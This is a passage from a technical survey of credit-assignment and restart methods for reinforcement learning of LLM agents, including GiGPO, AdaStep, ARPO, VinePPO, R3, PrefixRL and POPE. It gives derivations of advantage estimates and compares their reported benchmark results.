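In one of their examples, a shopping agent clicks the second item on a results page, finds that it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and succeeds. Another agent on the same page clicks "Next Page" and fails. The first agent's two clicks come four and two steps before the end of its run, so with a discount of 0.95 per step their discounted rewards are 0.81 and 0.90. The reward for "Next Page" is 0. With $F=1$, the step-level terms are +0.24, +0.33 and −0.57. The click on the first item correctly gets the most credit, but the click on the second item gets most of that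 amount too, because both belong to a run that succeeded.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO had a success rate of 90.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO, and 75.2% on WebShop, compared with 66.1%. The ALFWorld result sets $F$ to the standard deviation, while the WebShop result uses $F=1$, which did better there. The extra calculation took about half a second of a six-minute iteration.

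These environments suit GiGPO because their states often recur. Over 65% of the distinct states in ALFWorld training occurred more than once, partly because a weak agent keeps returning to the same states. In open-ended search, two agents rarely see exactly the same text after their first query, so GiGPO falls back to roughly plain GRPO. GiGPO also gives no signal when every rollout fails, since all the rewards it compares are zero.

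Matching states by what the agent currently sees also risks grouping steps with different histories, as *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. For example, two agents may see the same kitchen when only one of them has washed the pot.

### AdaStep: shrinking noisy step estimates

GiGPO adds the step-level term at full strength even when luck in later steps explains most of the difference between rollouts. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent must buy meat snacks in a certain flavour. Two rollouts make the same correct click on the flavour and both succeed, one in 8 steps and the other in 23. GiGPO gives that click a value of +3.33 in the 8-step rollout and −1.51 in the 23-step one. AdaStep reduces the step-level term where it is unreliable, which changes the values to +1.07 and +0.35.

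To find the right reduction, suppose the rollouts visit a state $s$ a total of $N$ times. Visit $i$ takes action $a_i$ and leads to reward $Y_i$. GiGPO's estimate before scaling is $\hat A_i=Y_i-\bar Y$, where $\bar Y$ is the mean over all $N$ visits, and the true advantage is $A_i=Q(s,a_i)-V(s)$. AdaStep looks for the weight $w$ that brings the estimate closest to the truth on average, so it minimises

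$$\mathbb{E}[(w\hat A_i-A_i)^2]=w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\hat A_i^2]-2w\,\mathbb{E}[\hat A_iA_i]+\mathbb{E}[A_i^2].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w^*=\mathbb{E}[\hat A_iA_i]/\mathbb{E}[\hat A_i^2]$.

If the visits are independent, both averages have simple forms. The denominator is the expected squared distance from a sample mean, which is $\frac{N-1}{N}\mathrm{Var}[Y]$. In the numerator, $\mathbb{E}[Y_iA_i]=\mathrm{Var}[Q]$, because $Y_i$ averages to $Q(s,a_i)$ and $A_i$ averages to zero. The mean $\bar Y$ contains $Y_i$ with weight $1/N$, and the other visits contribute nothing, so $\mathbb{E}[\bar YA_i]=\mathrm{Var}[Q]/N$. The numerator is therefore $\frac{N-1}{N}\mathrm{Var}[Q]$. The common factor cancels, which leaves

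$$w^*=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[Q]}{\mathrm{Var}[Y]}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid s,a]\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[Y]} .$$

The weight is the share of reward variation that comes from the choice of action. The trainer can use the expression on the right to estimate it from the spread of rewards among visits that took the same action.

Suppose that at step 5 of the search run, half of the rollouts search for all of Gossett's roles and succeed 60% of the time, while the other half search for television roles and succeed 5% of the time. Then $\mathrm{Var}[Q]=0.076$ and $\mathrm{Var}[Y]=0.219$, so the weight is 0.34. Even at a decision this important, about two-thirds of the variance in $Y$ comes from what happens afterwards. For a routine choice between actions that succeed 50% and 55% of the time, the weight is 0.0025.

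The estimate needs at least two different actions with at least two rewards each, which a group of eight rollouts often won't provide. When it doesn't, AdaStep uses a weight of 1, as GiGPO does. This worked better in tests than a weight of 0 or the average weight. The independence assumption is also doubtful when one rollout visits a state twice, as the shopping agent did, because both visits share an outcome.

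With Qwen2.5-7B, AdaStep raised GiGPO's success rate from 92.7% to 97.7% on ALFWorld and from 77.6% to 82.4% on WebShop. With two smaller models, the gains ranged from 0.7 to 9.4 points across three benchmarks. The credit calculation took only 1% longer than GiGPO's, so anyone already using GiGPO can try AdaStep with little extra computation.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* also varies the weight, but gives the step-level term more when the agent's response was improbable. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 96.9% success on ALFWorld, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed weight. Success fell to 88.5% when the scores used to set the weights were shuffled within each run.

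### ARPO and other branching rollouts

Branching deliberately creates states that several rollouts share. Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, noticed that a model's next words become much less predictable just after a tool returns a result. Their method, ARPO, starts with several complete rollouts and saves the remaining rollouts for branches. After each tool result, the model writes a few tokens and ARPO measures their entropy, which is high when many different words are likely. If the entropy has risen enough since the start of the run, ARPO starts extra continuations from that point. In their tests with 16 rollouts per question, starting with eight complete rollouts worked best.

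Tokens that several rollouts share get the average of those rollouts' advantages. If three rollouts share steps 1 to 4 and have advantages of +1.73, −0.58 and −0.58, the shared steps get +0.19. Standard GRPO code already produces roughly this average.

On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 43.7% when trained with ARPO and 36.9% with GRPO. In a separate comparison using a 7-billion-parameter model, ARPO was more accurate than GRPO with half as many tool calls during training, which saves money when each call is paid for.

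ARPO branches after a tool result, so it can't undo the call that produced it. In the search run, it might branch after the search engine returns Fiddler, but the television-only search would already be in the history. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) branches just before the tool call, and only when all the tool-using rollouts have failed. Entropy can also stay high for several steps in a row, and branching at each of them can use up the budget in one place, so *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (2025) penalises consecutive branches.

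BPO, a method from He and colleagues, combines branching with real snapshots. It finishes one rollout, returns to the steps where the agent was least certain, and compares only the continuations that share a state. On SWE-bench Verified, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 29.8% of tasks with BPO and 24.0% with GRPO, and the share of training steps with a usable advantage rose from 71% to 94%. On WebShop, branching at the least certain steps gave 67.8%, compared with 64.5% at random steps and 60.8% at the most certain steps. The paper also reports that BPO had about half the variance of GRPO, but this is only indirect evidence about gradient variance because it measured the gradient's length and not its direction.

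The sizes of these gains aren't comparable across papers because their baselines differ. Plain GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.5% on ALFWorld in He and colleagues' tests, 77.6% in Feng and colleagues' and 80.5% in Wang and colleagues'. BPO's 66.4% is below the last two of these baselines.

SPROUT restarts failed coding runs from earlier steps. After training with it, a 27-billion-parameter model solved 84.3% of tasks on SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard, compared with 74.5% after GRPO, and each training step took 2.28 hours instead of 3.77. Correcting the first action after a restart may contribute more to the improvement than restoring the earlier state. In a test without training, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% of DeepSWE tasks in one attempt. Restarting from a chosen step raised this to 49.6%, and adding a corrected first action, written after reading the test failures, raised it to 85.8%. The version without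 corrections ran fewer branches (183 against 325), which explains some of the gap but probably not most of it.

### When these methods cost less than a restart

When states repeat and some full rollouts succeed, GiGPO and AdaStep take less compute than restarts because they need no extra rollouts, saved states or error-finding. They are a good first choice for training in a simulated shop or household. A trainer can also combine them with restarts, as VSR did with GiGPO.

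Branching takes fewer steps overall than restarting when the agent often reaches the important decision by itself. In the eight-step search task, sixteen full runs take 128 steps, and eight full runs with eight branches halfway take 96. Sixteen restarts after step 4 take only 64, but checking the prefix with 25 continuations takes another 100. Restarting saves 32 steps per update compared with branching, so the prefix must be used four times before the savings exceed the steps used for the check. By then, the measured pass rate may be out of date.

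Saved prefixes become more useful when the agent rarely gets that far. If it identifies Gossett in 2 of 100 attempts, reaching step 5 once takes 50 attempts on average, or 200 steps for the first half alone. A rollout from a saved prefix always starts at step 5, whereas a branch can start there only after some rollout has reached it.

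## Running restarts in PPO-style training

GRPO needs a group of rollouts from each prefix. PPO compares a rollout with a critic's prediction, so it needs only one rollout per prefix, and a batch of the same size can cover more prefixes. That reduces the noise from differences between prefixes (see the section on variance). A critic can also give every step its own advantage. But errors in the critic's predictions can become errors in credit, and restarts put the agent in states where such errors are likely.

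PPO still needs a restart point from which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If the agent never succeeds from a prefix, an accurate critic predicts 0 there and every advantage is 0, as in a group whose rollouts all get the same reward.

### From predictions to advantages

PPO trainers usually compute advantages with *generalised advantage estimation*, or GAE, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed and tested on simulated walking robots. To judge the action at step $t$, the trainer can look one step ahead and rely on the critic for everything after that:

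$$\hat A_t^{(1)}=u_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)=\delta_t .$$

The trainer can also wait for $k$ actual rewards before relying on the critic:

$$\hat A_t^{(k)}=u_t+\gamma u_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}u_{t+k-1}+\gamma^kV(s_{t+k})-V(s_t)=\sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^l\delta_{t+l}.$$

The second equality holds because the predictions between $s_t$ and $s_{t+k}$ cancel in pairs. A short look ahead has little noise but inherits the critic's mistakes, while a long one depends more on the luck of a single rollout. GAE averages all of these estimates, giving the $k$-step one a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$. The term $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate that looks at least $l+1$ steps ahead, so its total weight is

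$$\gamma^l(1-\lambda)(\lambda^l+\lambda^{l+1}+\dots)=(\gamma\lambda)^l,$$

which gives $\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\delta_{t+l}$.

Now suppose there is no discount and the only reward, $R$, arrives $n$ steps after the decision. Collecting the terms for each prediction gives

$$\hat A_t=\lambda^nR+(1-\lambda)\sum_{m=1}^{n}\lambda^{m-1}V(s_{t+m})-V(s_t).$$

The weights on $R$ and on the later predictions add up to 1, so GAE compares the critic's prediction before the action with a weighted average of the actual outcome and those later predictions.

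If the critic predicts the same number $c$ everywhere, this reduces to $\hat A_t=\lambda^n(R-c)$. With $\lambda=0.95$, a decision 5 steps before the reward gets 77% of $R-c$, and a decision 40 steps before it gets 13%. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes nearly the same critic failure, called *value collapse*, on reasoning tasks with sparse rewards.

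More rollouts would not correct the imbalance between early and late decisions. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues show that an inaccurate critic introduces bias when $\lambda<1$ but not when $\lambda=1$.

These percentages assume one prediction per step. With one prediction per token and 300 tokens per step, the same $\lambda$ gives a decision one step before the reward only $0.95^{300}$ of the signal, or about two ten-millionths. Token-level critics for language models therefore usually use $\lambda=1$.

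### What a restart changes for the critic

A restart leaves out the early decisions, which are farthest from the reward. The remaining decisions stay the same distance from it. Step 5 of the search run comes three steps before the final answer whether the rollout begins at step 1 or at step 5. In a full run where the reward arrives 40 steps after the first decision, the critic's predictions make up 87% of the blend for that decision. If a restart leaves at most five steps between any decision and the reward, they make up at most 23%.

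Restarts can also help earlier decisions indirectly. Suppose they train the critic to assign a high value to a promising state in the middle of the task. When a full run reaches that state, the predicted value jumps, and a decision five steps earlier receives 77% of the jump as credit, even if the reward is another 35 steps away.

This only works if the critic is accurate at those states, and a critic trained on full runs may not be. It has seen few examples of states that the agent seldom reaches, and a teacher or a stronger model may have written the prefix in an unfamiliar style. The best related evidence comes from *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), which compared a PPO critic's predictions on mathematics problems with the success rate of 256 continuations from each step. The critic's error grew as solutions progressed. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the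 critic had memorised the openings, which look alike, and could not generalise to the more varied later steps. They did not test supplied prefixes, but these are likely to cause the same difficulty.

Critics can score well on common measures of quality despite such errors. The critics' predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in the true values, but for most of training, the 7-billion-parameter model's critic was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

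A critic error at the restart state is less harmful, because the prediction $V(s_t)$ is only a baseline and its error adds noise but no bias. If the true pass rate is 50% and the critic predicts 10%, then with $\lambda=1$ a success gets an advantage of +0.9 and a failure −0.1, instead of +0.5 and −0.5. The average squared advantage rises from 0.25 to 0.41.

When $\lambda$ is below 1, errors in the critic's predictions after an action can lead PPO to reinforce the wrong behavior. For example, a critic might predict 0.5 after a search written in the agent's own style and 0.1 after an equally good search in the teacher's style. PPO would then discourage the teacher's style whatever the results. A critic also has only the transcript as input. Zhang proves that when the transcript omits something that affects the outcome, the text, actions and rewards may not be enough to determine even whether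 a step helped or hurt.

The trainer should leave the prefix out of the critic's loss as well as the policy's. The weaker search agent, for example, succeeds 10% of the time from the bare question and 50% of the time once it has identified Gossett. If half of the rollouts restart from the Gossett state and the critic also trains on the prefix, it learns to predict a 30% chance of success from the bare question instead of 10%. The restarted rollouts shouldn't count toward that prediction, because the agent didn't have to find Gossett in them.

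A cautious trainer would start with $\lambda=1$, train the critic on restarted rollouts too, and compare its predictions with measured pass rates at the restart points. They would lower $\lambda$ only once the predictions match the pass rates, including at the states just after each restart.

### R3: sliding starts with PPO

Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced R3, an early use of restarts for language models, in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*. For each problem, they cut one correct written solution at several points, usually five or six, and had the model finish the solution from each cut. In the staged version, training begins with the cuts nearest the answer and moves back until the model starts from the bare question.

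The model first learns to imitate the solutions and is then trained using PPO with GAE. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. In mathematics, a wrong but numeric answer earns 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the dataset. The table gives Llama2-7B's accuracy on eight tasks in mathematics, logic, inference and reading, and separately on one of those tasks, the grade-school mathematics dataset GSM8K.

| Training | Average of eight tasks | GSM8K |
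|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60.2% | 41.6% |
| Reinforcement learning from the full task | 61.5% | 44.7% |
| Staged restarts | 62.8% | 47.7% |
| Mixed restarts (final R3) | 65.6% | 50.5% |

The staged version gained little because accuracy dropped sharply whenever training moved to a new stage. The final version, which worked best, mixes all the cuts from the start of training, so it is closer to the random-cut rule than to the "reverse curriculum" in the paper's title.

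The earliest starting points mattered most, evidently because practice near the end of a solution can't replace practice on most of the problem. Xi and colleagues divided the training data into five parts by starting point and left out one part at a time. Without the earliest starts, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50.5% to 44.7%, the same as with no restarts. Without the latest starts, it fell only to 48.9%. On the three other tasks tested, leaving out the earliest starts put R3 slightly below ordinary reinforcement learning.

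Xi and colleagues also tried giving larger rewards for success from earlier starts. This lowered average accuracy on three tasks from 63.8% to between 58.7% and 60.0%, possibly because the critic's only input is the text, which doesn't show where the supplied part ended. The same partial solution would then have a different expected reward depending on where the rollout began, and the critic could not predict which one applied.

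The size of the GSM8K gain is uncertain. R3 reached 50.5% only with the settings Xi and colleagues chose for the KL penalty and the partial reward. With the five other settings they tried, it scored between 44.1% and 46.6%, close to the baseline's 44.7%. They report no similar search for the baseline. The evidence is better when the model writes programs to solve GSM8K problems. R3 beat ordinary reinforcement learning on this task with all three models tested, by 3.2 to 5.8 points.

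Later restart methods have mostly used GRPO or a close relative instead of PPO. VSR, Prefix Sampling and AdaPrefix-GRPO also replace R3's fixed set of cuts with ones that depend on how often the agent succeeds.

### VinePPO: continuations that only measure

Kazemnejad and colleagues' own method, VinePPO, removes the critic and measures the values directly. The model writes a full solution from the bare question. From the start of each step, the current policy then samples $K$ continuations, and their average reward becomes the value estimate $\hat V$. The advantage of a step is

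$$\hat A_t=u_t+\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t),$$

and all tokens in the step share it. The trainer then discards the continuations and updates the policy on the original solution, from beginning to end.

VinePPO and prefix restarts both continue from the middle of a run, but they use the continuations differently.

| | VinePPO | Prefix restart |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the continuations | Measure how much each step helped | Train the policy |
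| Start of the runs used for training | The full task | The end of a prefix |
| Steps that receive credit | All steps of the run | Only steps after the prefix |
| Target of the training | Success on the full task | Success from the prefix |

VinePPO can therefore reward a good first half even when the run fails. In the search run, steps 1 to 4 would share a credit of +0.08 on average, as they would with a perfect critic, while a restart from step 5 gives them none. But VinePPO can only measure states that the agent reaches by itself. If the agent never finds Gossett, VinePPO has nothing useful to measure, whereas a restart can begin from a prefix that someone else supplied.

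The estimates are unbiased for any $K$, but noisy. Suppose the television-only search lowers the chance of success from 33% to 5%, so its true advantage is −0.28. With four continuations from before the search and four from after it, the standard error is 0.26, nearly as large as the effect. With nine from each point, Kazemnejad and colleagues' default, it is 0.17. In their tests with $K=1$, 3 and 9, more continuations gave higher accuracy and faster overall progress.

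On the MATH dataset of competition problems, VinePPO took longer per update but learned more from each one.

| Model | Time per update, PPO | Time per update, VinePPO | Speed-up in reaching PPO's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 s | 380 s | 3.0× |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 s | 583 s | 1.51× |

VinePPO outperformed PPO even though it used settings tuned for PPO, which makes the result more convincing. Both methods trained on whole solutions generated from the problem statement alone, so more accurate credit assignment can help without changing where training episodes start.

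The measurements would take much more compute on long agent runs. In a 20-step run, four continuations from the start of each step take $4\times(20+19+\dots+1)=840$ steps in total, if each continuation also ends at step 20.

| Use of the rollouts | Steps generated | Steps trained |
|---|---|---|
| One full run with a critic | 20 | 20 |
| One full run with VinePPO's measurements | 860 | 20 |
| One full run, measuring only before and after step 10 | 104 | 20 |
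| Four restarts from halfway | 40 | 40 |
| Eight full runs with GRPO | 160 | 160 |

VinePPO generates 43 steps for every step it trains on, compared with one for a restart. These counts exclude running a critic and checking a prefix. Re-entering the text is enough to resume from a step in mathematics, but agents often need the environment restored too (see the section on GRPO-style training). VinePPO would then need 80 restored copies of the environment for each run. For most agents, measuring only around a few suspected steps is more practical.

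### Critics that predict once per step

PPO for agents has also moved towards critics that make one prediction per step. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the history a token-level critic sees changes very differently within and between responses, growing by one token at a time within a response but by a whole web page or tool result between responses. The paper's critic makes one prediction after each observation, and the whole response that follows gets one advantage.

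Turn-PPO also clips each response as a whole, based on the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If each of 300 tokens becomes 0.1% more probable, the product is 1.35, which is above the usual limit of 1.2. Turn-PPO therefore clips much more often than token-level PPO, and Li and colleagues credit this with preventing unstable updates.

They compared the methods on WebShop and Sokoban and started every run from the full task. The table gives average rewards, which are on different scales for the two environments.

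| Environment and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, thinking off | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, thinking on | Collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The main benefit of PPO here was stability. Where GRPO did not collapse, the three methods were within 0.03 of each other. Li and colleagues tried to stop GRPO from collapsing on WebShop by removing the division by the standard deviation, removing the KL penalty, and using more questions with fewer rollouts each. None of these changes prevented the collapse, although the last delayed it.

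When the critic makes one prediction per step, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ can safely be below 1. On WebShop, where the instructions limit runs to ten actions, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ worked well. With these values, 35% of the final reward reaches the first of ten steps even if the critic is uninformative. Only 1% would reach a step 40 steps before the reward, so these settings may not suit longer tasks. Li and colleagues also found that the critic needs a learning rate 5 to 10 times the policy's, and that PPO did best with one rollout per question. If PPO also does best with one rollout per prefix, it should benefit from a large and varied store of prefixes.

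Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, combine both kinds of prediction. One critic produces a step-level and a token-level value, and the advantage of a token is

$$A^{\text{step}}+\alpha\,(A^{\text{token}}-\text{mean of }A^{\text{token}}\text{ within the step}).$$

Suppose a step has an advantage of −0.28 and contains three tokens with token-level advantages of −0.1, −0.1 and −0.7. With $\alpha=1$, subtracting the token-level mean of −0.3 and adding the step's advantage gives −0.08, −0.08 and −0.68. The average is still −0.28, but the last token gets most of the penalty. On WebShop, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 72.8% of the time with mean subtraction and 55.0% without it.

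The next table gives success rates for a vision-language model on Sokoban and a text model on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks.

| Method | Sokoban, sparse reward | Sokoban, dense reward | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| GiGPO | 63.8% | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| Token-level PPO | 35.4% | 29.2% | 40.6% |
| Turn-PPO | 78.1% | 78.7% | 50.7% |
| VETTA | 84.9% | 80.7% | 52.2% |

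Token-level PPO did far worse than GRPO on Sokoban with dense rewards, so using a critic was not enough by itself. Step-level prediction brought most of the improvement in this table, but token-level PPO slightly outperformed Turn-PPO on WebShop in the same paper. The smaller differences are uncertain because the Sokoban figures average three evaluations of each trained model, which doesn't capture variation between training runs.

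VETTA also uses a small critic, which keeps only the first two of the 28 layers in the text models. This cut the critic's share of training time on ALFWorld from 25.6% to 3.8% and gave a higher success rate than the full critic. Training a critic this small on restarted rollouts before the policy starts to use it would also take little compute.

### PPO or GRPO for restarts

A search found no direct comparison of PPO and GRPO with prefix restarts. R3 used PPO and most later restart methods used GRPO, but on different models and tasks, so their gains don't show which algorithm is better. The comparisons by Li and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues used full runs. Their results suggest that a step-level critic is worth trying, but neither group tested whether the critic stays accurate after a supplied prefix.

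Until someone runs that comparison, the choice between GRPO and PPO can depend on the prefixes. GRPO suits a small set of checked prefixes that the trainer uses repeatedly, because each group measures the pass rate from its own starting state. PPO suits a large set where each prefix appears only once or twice, if the critic can generalise between them.

PPO also handles key-step rewards better than GRPO, at least in theory. In the earlier example where no rollout succeeds, GRPO spreads the credit for matching the teacher over steps 5 to 8 (see the section on key-step rewards). PPO can assign the bonus of 0.5 to step 5 alone. An accurate critic predicts the group's average bonus, 0.225, before that step and 0 after it, so the matching step gets an advantage of +0.275 and steps 6 to 8 get 0.

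## Carrying the gain back to the start of the task

A deployed agent starts from the question with no prefix, but a masked restart trains only the steps after the prefix. An agent can therefore master the second half of a task without getting better at reaching it. Suppose the search agent always misidentifies Turman's co-star. If all its training starts after step 4, with Gossett already identified, its pass rate from there can climb to 100%. Starting from the question alone, it still scores 0 because it never identifies Gossett. Once the pass rate after step 4 reaches 100%, every rollout in a restarted group gets the same reward, so these groups provide no further training signal.

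The chain of eight choices from the section on variance suggests two ways to carry the gain back to the start of the task. The first is called *stitching*. If each choice has its own parameter, training the last four to perfection leaves the first four as coin flips, but it raises the pass rate on the full chain from 0.4% to 6.3% and the share of mixed groups from 3% to 40%. Full-task rollouts can then train the first four choices. Stitching works only if the batch includes full-task rollouts and the agent sometimes reaches the restart point unaided.

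If all eight choices share one parameter, as in the original example, restarts alone bring the full chain to 100%, because whatever improves the last choices also improves the first ones. A language model uses the same weights at every step, but a change that improves one step may do nothing for another. How much of the gain carries over has to be measured, and most of the evidence comes from math tasks.

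### PrefixRL and its two theorems

For PrefixRL, Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed in all 512 attempts. They kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each problem, then cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. The model trained on the resulting 3,000 prefixed problems together with the 1,000 originals.

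The objective is the sum of the pass rates on all 4,000 problems. By the consistency theorem, any policy that maximises this sum also maximises the pass rate on the original problems. This holds if the stored solutions are correct and the model can represent a policy that writes every one of them with certainty. That policy would score 100% on all 4,000 problems, including the originals, so any other policy that maximises the sum must do the same.

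The theorem therefore describes a perfect policy and does not rank imperfect ones. On one problem and its three prefixed versions, a policy that always succeeds with a prefix and never without one scores 3, while a policy that succeeds 80% of the time with a prefix and 50% without scores 2.9. The first policy scores higher even though it is useless in deployment. The theorem excludes this outcome only if a policy scoring 4 exists and training finds it. An agent in an unpredictable environment can't repeat a run with certainty, but the argument still works if one available policy is the best from every starting point.

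The other theorem concerns the number of samples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the best pass rate and that of the trained policy is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0)}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{T|\mathcal F|}{\delta}} .$$

Here $T$ is the number of updates, $N$ the number of continuations per update and $|\mathcal F|$ the number of critics the algorithm can choose from. The KL term measures how improbable the stored solutions, written by the policy $\mu$, are under the starting model $\pi_0$. The bound does not include the solution length $H$, apparently because of an error in the proof. The proof treats the gap in success as an average over the tokens of a solution, but the identity it relies on is a sum. Using the sum would multiply the bound by $H$.

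Even with that factor, the method differs greatly from ordinary training in the worst case, which resembles the tree in VPPO's proof. If a task has 30 binary choices and one correct path, a million full rollouts have less than a 0.1% chance of finding it. If that path is already stored, the algorithm can start just before the last choice and work backwards.

However, Setlur and colleagues ran a different algorithm from the one in the proof. The proof's algorithm uses a critic, tries the stored solution's next token half of the time, and restarts from every position. Their experiments used REINFORCE and never restarted earlier than 40% of the way through the solution. With that limit, a policy with a separate parameter for each choice in the 30-choice task would master the last 18 choices but have to guess the first 12, which works once in 4,096 attempts on average. If PrefixRL does well on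 the original problems, something the theory doesn't cover must be helping.

### Back-generalization

Setlur and colleagues isolated that effect by training only on prefixed problems and testing at every prefix length, including none. Accuracy rose first near the lengths used in training, then at shorter ones, and eventually on problems with no prefix. They call this *back-generalization*. When training used only very long prefixes, accuracy on problems with no prefix took much longer to improve, though the gain was measurable after 800 updates. When a different model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the long prefixes, transfer was still weak after 800 updates.

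Stitching could explain some of this gain, since the model may occasionally reach the later states unaided. But the openings of its answers changed too. On one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in nearly 90% of its continuations. Training steadily reduced that share and raised the use of Dirichlet's theorem, which had started below 2%. Both shifts also appeared early in the model's answers when it was given the problem without a prefix. Pure stitching would leave the early part unchanged, so training on the continuations must have changed it through the shared weights. The model also wasn't just copying its prefixes, since it moved away from the theorem that most of them mentioned.

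Another experiment tested how closely the prefix must relate to the task. The model had to solve one problem with a different problem and its full solution in the context. Two of the problems have a similar underlying structure. One is about how many games each team in a league can play, and the other is about how many friends each of 300 people can have. After training on the league problem with the friendship problem in the context, the model solved the league problem at least once in four attempts 63% of the time. By the same measure, it solved the friendship problem, on which it had never trained, 60% of the time, or about 20% per attempt. Ordinary training on the league problem alone raised its four-attempt success rate to only 18% and transferred little. Pairing either problem with an unrelated geometry problem gave no such benefit.

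The result is striking, but it comes from only three problems. The paper also gives incompatible initial success rates for them, below 1% in 32 attempts in one place and 6% to 12% in 16 attempts in another.

The main comparison is more reliable because it matched total compute and counted the sampling that produced the stored solutions as part of PrefixRL's compute. On the original training problems, PrefixRL finished 45 percentage points above the strongest alternative with Llama and 30 points above it with Qwen3-4B. That alternative fine-tuned the model on the stored solutions before reinforcement learning, and needed about twice the compute to reach the same accuracy. PrefixRL also raised the Llama model's single-attempt score from 38.2% to 61.3% on the AIME 2025 competition, and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025. These runs included the problems without prefixes, so the gains combine back-generalization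 with stitching and ordinary practice.

These results all come from math problems, without tools or an environment. A model solving a math problem can return to the beginning of its argument at any time, but an agent that restarts with Gossett already identified has no reason to search for the film's cast again. Its continuations may therefore contain nothing that resembles steps 1 to 4. An experiment with a related method suggests that this difference matters.

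### POPE: what happens when the model can't look back

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) start from human-written solutions to problems that Qwen3-4B failed to solve in 128 attempts. For each problem, they test evenly spaced prefixes and keep the shortest one from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. They add the prefix to half of the hard-problem training set. They instruct the model to study the partial solution, identify what it has already established, and continue.

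Changing only the instruction, to forbid the model from restating, paraphrasing or referring to the partial solution, made it do better on problems with prefixes but worse on the same problems without them. A trainer who looked only at the restarted rollouts would therefore have chosen the instruction that lowered performance from the start of the task.

Qu and colleagues argue that a model revisiting the early reasoning passes through states close to those it meets when it starts from nothing, so success from there teaches it something about the bare problem. A simpler explanation is also possible. Masking removes the supplied prefix from the loss but not the model's own restatement of it, so training reinforces the restated steps. The ban would prevent that. Under either explanation, an agent benefits less, because summarising earlier tool calls in its next thought doesn't give it practice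 at making them.

The table shows accuracy without a prefix. "Hard" refers to the 256 hard training problems, and some runs also included easier ones.

| Training problems | Hard, one attempt | Hard, 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with POPE | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

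When the training set contained only hard problems, prefixes added just two points to single-attempt accuracy, though they made noticeably more problems solvable within 16 attempts. They helped much more when the set also included easy problems. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, the tendency of training to keep improving tasks that already earn rewards at the expense of those that don't. The same could happen in agent training, where the tasks are usually a mix of easy and hard, because a hard task with no successful rollouts contributes no gradient to offset the updates from easy ones.

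### Depth Before Breadth: separate credit for getting there

Another approach is to reward the early steps for where they lead, rather than hope for transfer. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits each rollout in two. The agent writes eight short openings from one starting point. Openings with identical actions share an endpoint, even if the agent's thoughts differ. The trainer then samples two continuations from each distinct endpoint.

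Suppose the openings are the first four steps of the search question. Write $\hat V(e)$ for the average reward of the two continuations from endpoint $e$, and $m(e)$ for the number of openings that reached it. The *left advantage*, which every step of the opening receives, is

$$A^L(e)=\hat V(e)-\frac18\sum_{e'}m(e')\,\hat V(e').$$

| Endpoint | Openings | Continuations | $\hat V$ | Left advantage |
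|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossett identified | 4 | One success, one failure | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Another actor chosen | 3 | Two failures | 0 | −0.25 |
| Wrong film found | 1 | Two failures | 0 | −0.25 |

The *right advantage* compares each continuation with the other one from the same endpoint. Of the two continuations that start after Gossett is found, the successful one gets +1 and the failed one gets −1. The four continuations from the other endpoints get 0. The trainer then joins each opening to a randomly chosen continuation from its endpoint. If a run finds Gossett and then fails, steps 1 to 4 get +0.25 and the remaining steps get −1. GRPO would penalise every step of that run equally.

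These two numbers correspond to the two parts of the full-task gradient in the section on variance, and a masked restart supplies only the second part. The estimates are rough because, with only two continuations, an endpoint with a true pass rate of 50% gets an estimate of 0% a quarter of the time.

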